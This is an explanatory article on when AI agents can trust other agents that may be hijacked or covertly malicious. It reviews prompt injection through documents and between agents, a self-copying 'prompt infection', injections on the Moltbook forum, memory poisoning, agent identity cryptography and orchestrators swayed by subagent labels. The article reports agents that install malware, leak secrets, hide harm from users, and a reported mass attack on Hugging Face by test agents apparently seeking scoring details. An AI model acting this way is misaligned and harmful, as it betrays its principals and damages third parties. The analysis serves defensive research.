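# Trust between AI agents when either party may be compromised

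## When either of two transacting agents may be compromised

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act for someone. Companies and individuals have begun to let their agents trade with, share data with and delegate work to agents that other people run. The problem of trust between AI agents is when one should go ahead with such a transaction, given that the other may be working against it. Research on this problem combines computer security with an older literature on exchange between strangers.

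The example throughout is a small manufacturer buying $8,000 of machine parts. Its agent searches the web, finds a supplier whose sales desk is also an agent, negotiates a price and delivery date by message, and places the order. The two agents have never dealt with each other, and the supplier wants payment before shipping.

The manufacturer is the buying agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for. The manufacturer's counterparty is the supplier together with its agent. Inside each agent, the language model reads the task and any incoming material, and produces text. The harness, ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions and can block them. A tool is anything the harness lets the model operate, here a web search, a mailbox and a payment service. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient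 Institute study prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent's loop as planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and repeating.

Trade between AI agents is still small. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had a Claude agent and a $100 budget. In one week the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human approval of any of them, though Anthropic does not recommend deploying agents that way. Agents at an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026 spent more than $1,000 in a day, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to each other. The software that negotiates with suppliers for Walmart still deals with people.

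These agents are unusual trading partners because a language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it, in a web page, a product listing or a message, and the agent mistakes it for instructions. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, conclude that this makes any scheme vulnerable if it assumes an agent will keep to its original training or rules.

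### Four counterparties that can look alike

The supplier's agent may be honest and competent, in which case the parts arrive, or it may be honest but mistaken. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case with more at stake. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start of the negotiation, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller could rely only on its agreement with a buyer that had the authority when the talks began.

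The agent may also be hijacked. For example, an honest supplier's agent may read planted text and start giving buyers an outsider's account number. Or the agent may be covertly malicious, appearing cooperative while it pursues a harmful aim. That aim may come from its principal, such as a firm that plans to take the $8,000 and ship nothing, or from the model itself, if training has left it with goals that nobody chose. "Compromised" covers both hijacked and covertly malicious agents.

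| The supplier's agent is | What the buyer sees before paying | What the buyer sees afterwards | Where a penalty lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest and competent | a plausible offer from the supplier's real account | the right parts | nowhere |
| honest but mistaken | the same, perhaps with terms that do not quite fit together | wrong parts, wrong quantity or a late delivery | on the supplier, who can fix the fault |
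| hijacked | the supplier's real account, perhaps with new payment details | no parts, and a supplier who never received the money | on the supplier, while the outsider keeps the money |
| covertly malicious | a plausible offer, possibly with a good record behind it | no parts or bad ones, and an excuse | on whoever planned the fraud, if the buyer can find them |

The buyer has to decide on what it can see before paying, when all four agents can look much the same. Proof of identity does not separate a hijacked agent from a sound one. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out that an agent can be legitimate, properly authorised and working as its makers intended, and still do harm because somebody has manipulated its inputs. Conversation is not a good test either. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark built on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to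 find a hidden enemy among them. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even for competent human players. Playing Werewolf is quite different from ordering parts, but the direction of the result is discouraging, and Reid and colleagues conclude that among strangers an agent loses the ability to tell a misunderstanding from an attack.

Penalties can deter some of these counterparties. A fraudulent supplier has money, a business name and perhaps a licence, so a lawsuit, a forfeited deposit or a bad rating can discourage it from cheating. An outsider who hijacks an honest supplier's agent risks none of these in the transaction, because the supplier pays the refund and receives the bad rating. This gives the supplier a reason to secure its agent better but does nothing to discourage the attacker. Threatening the agent itself achieves even less. Reid and colleagues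 note that dismissal and liability have no effect on software whose identity is transient, so if the harmful aim is the model's own, the penalty again falls on a principal who did not choose that aim. All penalties also depend on detection. Hu and Rong observe that money staked against misconduct does not stop misconduct that nobody detects, whereas hard limits on what an agent can do contain the damage whatever its intent.

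### Why an agent cannot vouch for itself

The supplier can inspect the manufacturer's agent no better than the manufacturer can inspect the supplier's. An outsider may have manipulated the agent placing the order into buying parts for delivery to a different address. The manufacturer cannot be sure of its own agent either, and asking the agent would help little, because the same model that read the outsider's planted text also writes the answer. An instruction that can make the model change the delivery address can also make it report that nothing is wrong.

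The nearest evidence on this point is indirect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest, run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which attackers tried to make an agent do harm and leave no sign of it in its final reply. They succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models. Because the contest tested what agents tell their users, it does not settle what a model might discover about itself under careful questioning, but a buyer with $8,000 at risk would be unwise to rely on such questioning.

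So some of the checks have to sit outside the agent's own model. The manufacturer's harness can hold a list of approved payees and refuse transfers to any other account, however persuasive the model's reasoning. But the manufacturer and the supplier cannot see each other's harnesses, and Reid and colleagues count this opacity among the main risks when agents from different organisations meet. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) therefore requires that the model and prompt an agent is actually running be open to checking, because its behaviour depends on both. Such a check would expose a swapped model or altered standing instructions, but it would miss a hijack through a web page the agent had read, because the model and standing instructions would still be the approved ones.

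Leaving the amount of checking to the model is also risky because a hijacked partner keeps its good record. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust as the drop in costly verification once a partner had built up a good record, compared with the same model without memory. The more capable models cut their checks on a proven partner by roughly 60–85%. That is sensible when the partner's conduct is stable, and the models that kept verifying everything hesitated longer and failed more often through indecision than through misplaced trust. Rules in the harness can keep a check in place for the payments that matter most, even with a proven partner, and let the small ones through.

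### How sure the buyer has to be

No set of checks brings certainty, and the manufacturer still has to decide. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay of 1981/82, treated the placing of trust as a bet. Let G be the gain if the counterparty performs honestly, L the loss if it does not, and P the probability of honest performance. Someone who neither seeks nor avoids risk should deal when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

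P × G > (1 − P) × L

Coleman wrote this as P/(1 − P) > L/G. Solved for P, it becomes

P > L/(G + L).

His leading example was a London banker who arranged £200,000 for a Norwegian shipowner within minutes, on the strength of one telephone call and with no contract. The banker knew L exactly but G only roughly, since G consisted mostly of future business. He had to judge P, and Coleman argues that merchant banks seek information because it can move their estimate of P clearly above or below the break-even point.

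Suppose the manufacturer saves $500 by using this supplier instead of its usual one, and stands to lose the full $8,000. The threshold is 8,000/8,500, or 94.1%. A buyer who puts the chance of honest performance at 90% should walk away, because it would lose $350 on average. Now suppose the supplier accepts 5% in advance and the rest after inspection, which cuts L to $400. The threshold drops to 400/900, or 44.4%, and the same buyer expects to gain $410. Limiting the loss makes the deal worthwhile even though the buyer has learned nothing new about the supplier. Even a buyer who sees only a 50% chance of honest performance can deal, as long as it cannot lose more than it stands to gain.

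This substitution matters because P is hard to estimate for a stranger's agent, while the buyer can often set L through its own harness and terms. But if the safeguard costs $100 however the deal turns out, the gain falls to $400, the loss rises to $500 and the threshold goes back up to 55.6%.

The rule depends on accurate estimates of L and P, and L is easy to understate. The figure of $8,000 assumes that the worst outcome is paying for nothing, but an agent with access to customer files or passwords can lose those as well, and a cap on payments does not protect them. P can also change with the stakes. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest, so a string of honest $50 orders is weaker evidence about the $8,000 order than it seems. The same inequality applies to the supplier. If it ships before it is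 paid, G is its profit on the sale and L is what the parts cost it.

### Longer chains of agents

The calculation should also include the buyer's agent, since a hijack on either side can ruin the deal. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of n agents is compromised is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 4.0% for the pair and 18.3% for an order that passes through ten agents (a purchasing agent, a broker, a shipper, a payment agent and so on).

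Suppose any compromised agent in the chain could cause the whole $8,000 loss, and nothing else can go wrong. A chain of three agents then roughly meets the 94.1% threshold and breaks even, while a chain of four falls below it and has an expected loss. With ten agents, the deal makes sense only if the possible loss is below about $2,230.

The 2% is an illustrative assumption. In the Gray Swan contest, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attack attempts succeeded, depending on the model, but that is a rate per attack, not the share of agents compromised at a given moment. The 18.3% also assumes that agents are compromised independently, which is doubtful. Many agents run on the same few models, and Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If agents tend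 to fail together, the chance that a chain contains at least one compromised agent is lower than 18.3%, but a failure is more likely to affect several agents at once, including any agent assigned to check the others.

### Who governs both agents

The rules that bind the two sides determine how much the manufacturer can learn about P and how far it can reduce L. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

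Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. The buying agent might, for example, order the parts from another division of the same company. Trust is based on provenance. The company knows who built the selling agent, which permissions it has and whom to call if it goes wrong, and it can switch the agent off. Something the agent has read since it was built could still have hijacked it, and the company could not tell this from provenance, but it can apply every control itself.

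Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement among themselves or on the terms of a marketplace between them. The manufacturer relies on the marketplace to admit sellers, enforce a standard format for orders and settle disputes. In Coleman's account of intermediaries, an adviser who vouches for the supplier stakes only the credibility of his advice and improves the buyer's estimate of P, while a guarantor reduces L by agreeing to cover the loss if he is wrong. A marketplace may play either role, both or neither. At this tier the manufacturer can no longer recover money or data on its own once it has crossed to another organisation, and must rely on cooperation, contract or the courts, which work only as fast as the people involved.

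In open environments, such as when a buyer's agent finds a supplier through a web search, nobody governs both agents, so any trust between them has to be verified. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it looks at first, and describe two ways to operate on that assumption. A company can limit what its agent can do so that a bad encounter does little harm, or it can join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity and reputation. However, they judge the infrastructure for identity and reputation largely immature and warn that the agents it is meant to check can attack it.

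A company can end up in a looser tier than it planned for. When a customer sends software to shop at a sales desk built for human customers, the desk is dealing with an outside agent, and the company may not know it.

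## How one compromised agent takes over another

An outsider who hijacks one agent can sometimes use it to control others. Suppose the manufacturer runs two agents. Its purchasing agent searches the web and reads suppliers' documents but cannot spend money. Its payments agent reads nothing from outside and pays the invoices that the purchasing agent sends it. This division is meant to keep outsiders away from the agent with access to the bank account.

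An attacker can get around the separation between purchasing and payment by hiding an instruction in a supplier's catalogue. The purchasing agent reads the catalogue and mistakes the instruction for part of its task. It can't make payments itself, so it sends a request to the payments agent. The payments agent pays because the request is in the usual form and comes from the purchasing agent, which sends it all its requests. Proof of the sender's identity doesn't help, since the request really does come from the purchasing agent. The payments agent also can't check the request against a second source, because everything it learns about suppliers comes through the purchasing agent.

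An attack can spread between companies in the same way, from a supplier's hijacked sales agent to the manufacturer's purchasing agent. A secretly malicious supplier doesn't need the planted text, because its own agent can write the instruction. An attack can also start without an outside attacker. According to the evaluation organisation METR, in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents under test joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

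### The July 2025 baseline

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared this path with more direct attacks on 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. Each attack tried to make an agent install malware on a test machine. In the simplest setup, a user directly asked an agent that could run commands to install it. In the document setup, a user asked a harmless question, and the agent looked up a document in which the attacker had hidden the request. In the peer setup, an agent that could not run commands read the poisoned document and then sent messages to a second agent that could. The second agent saw only those messages.

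The researchers tried six wordings on each model and ran each wording up to three times. The last column of the table adds up their detailed results for every pairing of model and wording.

| The request came from | Models that ran the malware at least once | Pairings of model and wording that worked |
|---|---|---|
| a user | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| a document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) |
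| another agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The paper's best-known result is that every model ran the malware when another agent asked, but it counts a model as vulnerable after a single success in up to 18 attempts. If attempts were independent, a model that ran the malware one time in ten would still have an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The last column is more informative, and it shows a gap of only seven percentage points between requests from a user and requests from another agent.

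Models varied widely around that average, and requests from another agent made the most difference for the models that were otherwise hardest to attack. Llama 4 refused all six wordings of the request when they came from a user or a document, but carried out four when they came from another agent. Claude 4 Opus carried out two for a user, one from a document and five for another agent. Most of the other models already obeyed users so readily that a request from another agent could add little, and five of them carried out fewer wordings for another agent than for a user.

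Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to other agents than to people. Their design does not establish that the sender made the difference, because two other things changed along with it. The users' requests contained odd spelling and heavy pressure to comply, whereas the first agent passed on only the command. The receiving agent's standing instructions also included a statement that other agents would call on it to carry out operations. Separating these explanations would require sending the same message once from a user and once from an agent.

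If the manufacturer's payments agent looked for strange or pushy language, it would find none, because the purchasing agent has already removed it. Even an agent that recognises a malicious request may still carry it out. Five of the models ran the malware for a user even though they had identified the request as malicious in their reasoning. Lupinacci and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to treat having a tool as permission to use it. The user would usually have noticed nothing, because in about nine out of ten pairings in the peer setup, they still received a correct answer to their original question.

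The attacks' success depended partly on the receiving agent's tools. In repeat tests on three models, a tool for testing network connections replaced full command access. Users and documents could still get malware through this tool, but in the peer setup all three receiving agents extracted the network address they needed and ignored the rest of the message. When the tool was instead a file search that could also launch other programs, the peer attack worked on all three again. Restricting an agent to a narrow tool therefore gives some protection, but not if the tool has extra functions an attacker can use.

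These results are for models from mid-2025, and rates for current models may differ. In the Gray Swan contest, published in 2026, attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, compared with 58% for poisoned documents here. Progress may explain part of the gap, but the attacks, tasks and counting methods also differed. The contest also tested text planted in material that agents read, so it doesn't show how the same models respond to a request from another agent.

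### Telling a model whom to trust

If agents obey colleagues because they trust them, changing the level of trust should change what they do. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to test this in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They propose a "trust-vulnerability paradox", in which greater trust helps agents work together but also makes them more likely to give away secrets. No agent is hijacked in their experiment. One agent holds sensitive information, another asks for it, and the holder may reveal too much while following its own instructions.

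The researchers wrote 19 role-plays set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. In one, a manager guards the code to a gold warehouse and an employee wants it. They ran each role-play at three levels of trust, labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, producing 1,488 conversations in total. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final output of the agent holding the information contained more than the minimum the task required. The strictest version of the measure, which the researchers describe as an upper bound, sets that minimum at zero, so any sensitive item counts. They used a set of rules and an automatic classifier to detect such items.

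The researchers compared four models, and they ran one of them, DeepSeek, under three frameworks, the software that passes messages between the agents.

| Model | Framework | Over-exposure at low trust | at default trust | at high trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% |
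| DeepSeek | LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek | AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% |

Over-exposure rose with trust in every row, most steeply for Llama 3 8B, a small model the researchers ran on their own hardware. The framework mattered about as much as the trust level. At low trust, DeepSeek leaked in 12% of conversations under AgentScope and 38% under AutoGen. Going from low to high trust also added about 26 points on average across the three frameworks. Individual role-plays did not always follow the trend. When the employee falsely claimed to carry orders from the boss, DeepSeek under AutoGen leaked in 80% of conversations at low trust and 40% at high trust.

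A second measure, "authorization drift", is meant to show how strongly each system reacts to trust. It is the variance of the three over-exposure rates, with equal weights:

drift = [(r₁ − m)² + (r₂ − m)² + (r₃ − m)²] / 3,

where m is their mean. Xu and colleagues present the fact that drift is positive as evidence for the paradox, but a variance cannot be negative, and it would be positive even if leaks became rarer as trust grew. One of their values also appears to be wrong. They give LangGraph a drift of 0.0296, the highest of the three frameworks, whereas their own formula and rates yield about 0.009. AgentScope, at 0.0268, then reacts most strongly.

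The experiment probably doesn't measure trust between agents. A sentence in the holder's prompt sets the trust level by telling the holder that it trusts the other party very much or not at all. The method also specifies in advance that higher trust loosens the disclosure rules and adds detail to the answers, so the design itself may cause part of the increase in leaks. Several prompts change the facts as well as the holder's attitude. In one Mars role-play, the distrusted colleague has misused medical supplies before, while the trusted one has proved responsible, so an agent that shares more with the trusted colleague is using evidence sensibly.

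The measure also counts some disclosures that are necessary in the story. When the gold warehouse catches fire, the manager cannot carry the gold out alone, and the employee needs the code to help. Under the strictest version of the measure, giving the employee the code is still over-exposure. Xu and colleagues offer little separate evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust improves cooperation. The success rates they quote for Llama 3 8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its over-exposure rates, and the graph they cite for success plots over-exposure.

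The evidence supports only a narrower finding, that models reveal more when their prompt describes the other party as trustworthy. This still matters in commerce because an agent's notes on its suppliers are descriptions of this kind, and an attacker who could alter them might get the agent to disclose more without giving it any instructions. *Trust Between AI Agents* measured trust itself better, because its models reduced their checks in response to a partner's actual record.

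Over-exposure averaged 41% when the asker cited an emergency or something outside the normal task, but 20% when the asker impersonated someone else. A covertly malicious counterparty would therefore benefit from sounding urgent and helpful. At high trust, splitting the secret among several agents cut Llama 3 8B's leak rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a supervising agent cut it to 36%. At low trust, splitting raised the rate from 5% to 15%, partly because the strict measure counted the extra messages as slight exposure.

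### Injections that copy themselves

An injection can spread beyond a second agent if it also contains instructions for each agent to pass it on. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari demonstrated this in 2024 and called it "prompt infection". According to Lupinacci and colleagues, the malicious prompts copied themselves across connected agents and could be used for data theft, fraud or disruption. More powerful models carried out the attacks more effectively. Labelling messages as model output helped but was not enough by itself. The spread also depended partly on the agents' surroundings, so the demonstration did not isolate the effect of messages between agents.

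How far such an injection travels depends on who reads each agent's output. Let k be the number of agents that read what a hijacked agent writes, and p the chance that a reader obeys and passes the instruction on. Each hijacked agent then hijacks on average

R = k × p

others. If R is above 1 the injection tends to spread, and if it is below 1 it dies out.

In a company where each agent reports to one other, an injection that hijacks its reader 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of surviving five handovers (0.8⁵). On a public forum where 1,000 agents read each post, an injection that succeeds with 0.2% of readers lets each hijacked agent hijack two more on average, so the number of newly hijacked agents doubles each round. A success rate low enough to contain an injection in a small system can therefore still let it spread through a large one. These figures are illustrative,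 and the calculation ignores moderators and agents that read the same text twice.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon reported about 1.5 million registered agents. Tenable, a security company, describes it as a site for OpenClaw agents, which check in every four hours to read posts. OpenClaw is free software that runs on a person's own computer or in the cloud. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an agent can use its owner's files, browser and command line, and that a security firm found a malicious web page could hijack one during ordinary browsing. An agent that reads an instruction in a forum post could therefore carry it out on the computer where it runs. Moltbook requires human approval for private messages but not for most other functions.

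*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, covers the forum's first 72 hours. They found 506 prompt injections aimed at the agents reading the forum's 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments, and put this at 2.6% of all content.

There were far fewer than 506 attackers. Riegler and Gautam found that one account had published 60 posts with hidden requests to vote for a post and follow another account, and 59 of them were duplicates. A different account had written 17 of the 28 comments that contained ready-made commands. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people were behind this and that the agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". The accounts were therefore closer to covertly malicious agents acting for hostile principals than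 to hijacked agents.

Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques effective, but they counted attempts and did not record how many agents obeyed. An experiment by the security firm Zenity Labs, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, provides better evidence. Zenity's researchers published Moltbook posts with links to their own website, which did nothing but record each visit. Within a week, more than 1,000 distinct agent installations in over 70 countries had visited it. However, following a link is a much smaller step than installing software or paying an invoice, and an agent may open links as part of its normal work. The success rate is also unknown because we don't know how many agents read the posts.

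The Decoder also reports that posts telling a story worked, whereas crude prompt injections did not. Newer agents may have become better at spotting obvious attacks, though differences in setting could also explain the result. The result also casts doubt on the 506 as a measure of danger, because a search for hidden instructions and ready-made commands would tend to find the crude injections.

Fortune (2026) warned that attacks could spread on a mass scale where agents constantly build on one another's output, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* described a cascade in which one injection passes through the whole system. Neither the count of injections nor the Zenity experiment measured this kind of spread. Zenity's visitors had read the researchers' own posts, so their visits don't show how many agents would have passed the link on.

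### From laboratory rates to deployed agents

A laboratory success rate measures how often an attack works once it reaches its target. Lupinacci and colleagues placed their hidden text next to relevant material so the agent would likely retrieve it. They also gave the agents only brief standing instructions, with a general request to work securely, to test the models without added protection. A deployed agent may never meet the planted text, and its harness may block the action even if the model obeys. Suppose one order in 1,000 exposes the purchasing agent to an attack, the attack gets through both agents 81% of the time, and the harness stops nine out of ten bad payments. The risk per order is 0.001 × 0.81 × 0.1, or about one in 12,000.

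Repeated attempts raise the risk. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, and an attacker can keep changing the wording. Attacks can also build up slowly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks accumulating over several sessions, such as false entries planted in an agent's memory for later use. One attack in the survey, MINJA, planted such entries 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries, which any counterparty can send. That figure doesn't measure the harm the entries later cause.

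The peer experiment's results may not apply to agents run by different companies. The experiment falls under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, and the receiving agent's instructions tell it to work for the other agent. A supplier's sales agent has no such duty to the manufacturer's agent, so it may be less ready to obey. But neither company can restrict the tools of the other's agent, and either agent may be covertly malicious from the start.

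Even an old attack success rate can disprove a claim of safety. Llama 4's results show that a model that behaves well with users may still behave badly with other agents. A company that tests its payments agent only with requests typed by people has not tested how it handles instructions from other agents, which will make up most of the instructions it receives.

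## Proving who an agent is and what software it runs

Before the manufacturer can judge the supplier's agent, it has to know that the messages come from that agent, not an impostor using the supplier's name. This problem is much older than AI agents, and ordinary cryptography solves most of it. Finding out which software the agent runs is harder, because the manufacturer has to trust hardware in someone else's building.

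### Signatures, certificates and a fresh challenge

To sign messages, the supplier generates two matching numbers. It keeps one secret (the private key) and gives the other to anyone who asks (the public key). In the family of signatures that includes the widely used Ed25519, the private key is a number x and the public key is y = gˣ. Here g is a fixed, public value, and the arithmetic takes place in a setting where nobody knows a practical way to work back from y to x. To sign a message m, the supplier picks a secret one-time number r and computes

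R = gʳ, e = H(R, y, m), s = r + e × x,

where H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The signature is the pair (R, s). The manufacturer accepts it if

gˢ = R × yᵉ,

which holds because g^(r + e×x) = gʳ × (gˣ)ᵉ. The check needs no secret, and changing a single letter of the message changes e and makes it fail. But r has to stay secret too, since anyone who learns it can compute the private key as (s − r)/e.

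A public key alone does not show whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer the buyer already trusts, that links the key to a name. An impostor can still obtain a valid certificate for a web address one letter away from the supplier's. The manufacturer's harness should therefore compare the certified name with one from an independent source, such as a trade register or an old invoice.

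Anyone can copy a certificate, so the supplier's side must also prove that it holds the matching private key at that moment. A standard mutual challenge and response works like this:

1. The manufacturer's harness sends a fresh random number and a temporary public value gᵃ, keeping a secret.
2. The supplier's side replies with its own random number, its own temporary value gᵇ and its certificate. It signs the whole exchange so far, including both random numbers.
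3. The manufacturer's harness checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, confirms that the certificate is still valid, and uses the public key in it to check the supplier's signature.
4. The manufacturer's harness sends its own certificate and signature, and the supplier's side makes the same checks.
5. Both sides compute the same session key from g^(a×b), use it to protect their messages, and delete it afterwards.

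An attacker who replays yesterday's signature fails because today's random number is different. An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but cannot feasibly compute the session key from them.

### InterSAGE and the place of the private key

An ordinary web certificate links a key to a domain name and contains nothing about the agent behind it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a credential for agents called an Agent Identity Card, in which a registry signs the agent's identifier, its public key and an upper limit on its permissions. Before signing, the registry checks who developed the agent, the hash of its code, who operates it and where it runs, so a thief who steals the operator's login cannot register different code under the original developer's name. However, these checks happen when the card is issued, so the card is evidence of what code the operator registered, not of what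 the agent is running now.

In this design, a separate component called the kernel holds the private key. The agent can ask the kernel to sign something but cannot read the key. This is essential because a language model can repeat anything it has read. If the key were in the model's prompt, or in a file the model could open, an outsider could plant text that got the model to send the key out. The outsider could then impersonate the supplier from any computer until someone noticed and cancelled the certificate. With the key in the kernel, the outsider can get signatures only through the hijacked agent, and loses that ability when the supplier shuts the agent down.

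Zou and colleagues describe three places to keep the key: a protected file for development and testing, the operating system's key store for normal use, and an isolated area of the processor for high-risk use. The file offers weak protection if the agent can run commands, because an agent running under the account that owns the file can probably read it. Even with the strongest option, a hijacked agent can still ask for a signature on a fraudulent order. In their security analysis, Zou and colleagues assume that the kernel never signs without authorisation, but it needs rules to recognise an unauthorised order.

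InterSAGE's handshake also departs from the standard one in ways that weaken it. Each side signs its own random number instead of the other side's, and the session key is a hash of the two numbers and the two signatures, all of which cross the network. As written, the steps would let an eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection compute the session key. Encrypting the connection would keep outsiders out, but a malicious supplier could still forward the manufacturer's signed number to a third company and pose as the manufacturer, because the signature does not name its intended recipient. The rule that each number works only once would not prevent this, since the third company has never seen that number before.

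Signing the other side's number together with both names would close this gap. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications, so the design still needs checking.

### Tokens that a thief can and cannot use

After the handshake, a service often gives the agent a token to show with each later request. A bearer token works for whoever holds it. Keeping one in an agent is risky because a planted instruction may cause the model to paste it into a message. A bearer token stolen at a random point in its life stays usable for half that life on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute one.

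A key-bound token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key. With each request, the harness has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a thief without that key can't use the token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has published two standards for this. One ties the token to the certificate that the agent uses for its encrypted connection. The other, DPoP, adds to each request a short signed statement that includes the request's address, type and time. Neither stops a hijacked agent from making a harmful request with its own token.

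The US standards agency NIST has taken a similar approach. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) contains draft recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers. On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens. They apply whether a person or an agent uses the tokens.

### Agent identity standards in December 2026

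The established standards identify software and control its access, but they were not written for software that chooses its own actions. Forkast's *What is agent identity* reported in mid-2026 that no single agent identity standard had been ratified. Companies can already apply the IETF's existing standards to agents. These include OAuth 2.0, which gives an application limited access to someone's account, and the two kinds of key-bound token.

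Documents written specifically for agents have much less standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, which publishes it on the same website as its standards. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed "agent passport" and five levels of trust, but it does not define a protocol. No part of the IETF has adopted the draft, and it expires on 27 February 2027 unless someone updates it. A draft that an IETF working group adopts has more support, but the group can still change or abandon it.

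In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting the two. Of these servers, 99.4% had no cryptographic identity check, message signing or protection against replayed messages. Sharif reports this figure in a draft that argues for new safeguards, so it needs independent confirmation.

NIST's work on agents is also at an early stage. In February, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began by publishing a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask whether a project was worthwhile and what it should cover. The paper drew about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST said that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards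 or start afresh, and that more favoured adapting.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a NIST blog post published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they give each agent its own identity, separate from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for minimal, temporary access and a record of actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet these principles. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide, but in November it was still seeking comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", from "super intelligence", is the US government's new abbreviation for AI). The manufacturer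 can therefore require a supplier to use key-bound tokens, but not yet to comply with a NIST standard for agent identity.

### When a trusted name does harm

Better proof of identity can backfire if agents trust a proven name too much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, which are agents that divide a job among other agents. The researchers built 1,890 tasks around risks such as a poisoned add-on or a web page with planted instructions. In each task the orchestrator could call on four subagents, three that worked for the user and one that the researchers had secretly given a risky goal. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had chosen.

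Each subagent had a label that, depending on the task, gave its model, whether it was a top or cheaper model, or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers showed the orchestrator some labels truthfully, swapped others and hid the rest. They tested eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, across three harnesses and obtained 27,826 valid runs. Another language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed reasonably well with experts' scores on a sample of 96.

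The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on how often the risky answer determined the action, which rose from 18.1% to 25.3% of tasks. Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the label. But in the examples they print, the models behind the labels also change, so the comparison may not isolate the label's effect.

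The paper's best-known figure is that orchestrators acted on the risky answer 72.0% of the time even when another subagent contradicted it. This is an average over 16 combinations of model and harness, which ranged from 48% to 100%. It covers only runs in which such a contradiction arrived, so it is not the share of all tasks that went wrong. Runs with a contradiction appear to be uncommon, since the paper counts 760 in which a subagent kept its authority after one, under 3% of the total.

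The researchers also tried three defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the harm left at the end of the task, with higher scores being worse.

| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels proven genuine | Check required before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

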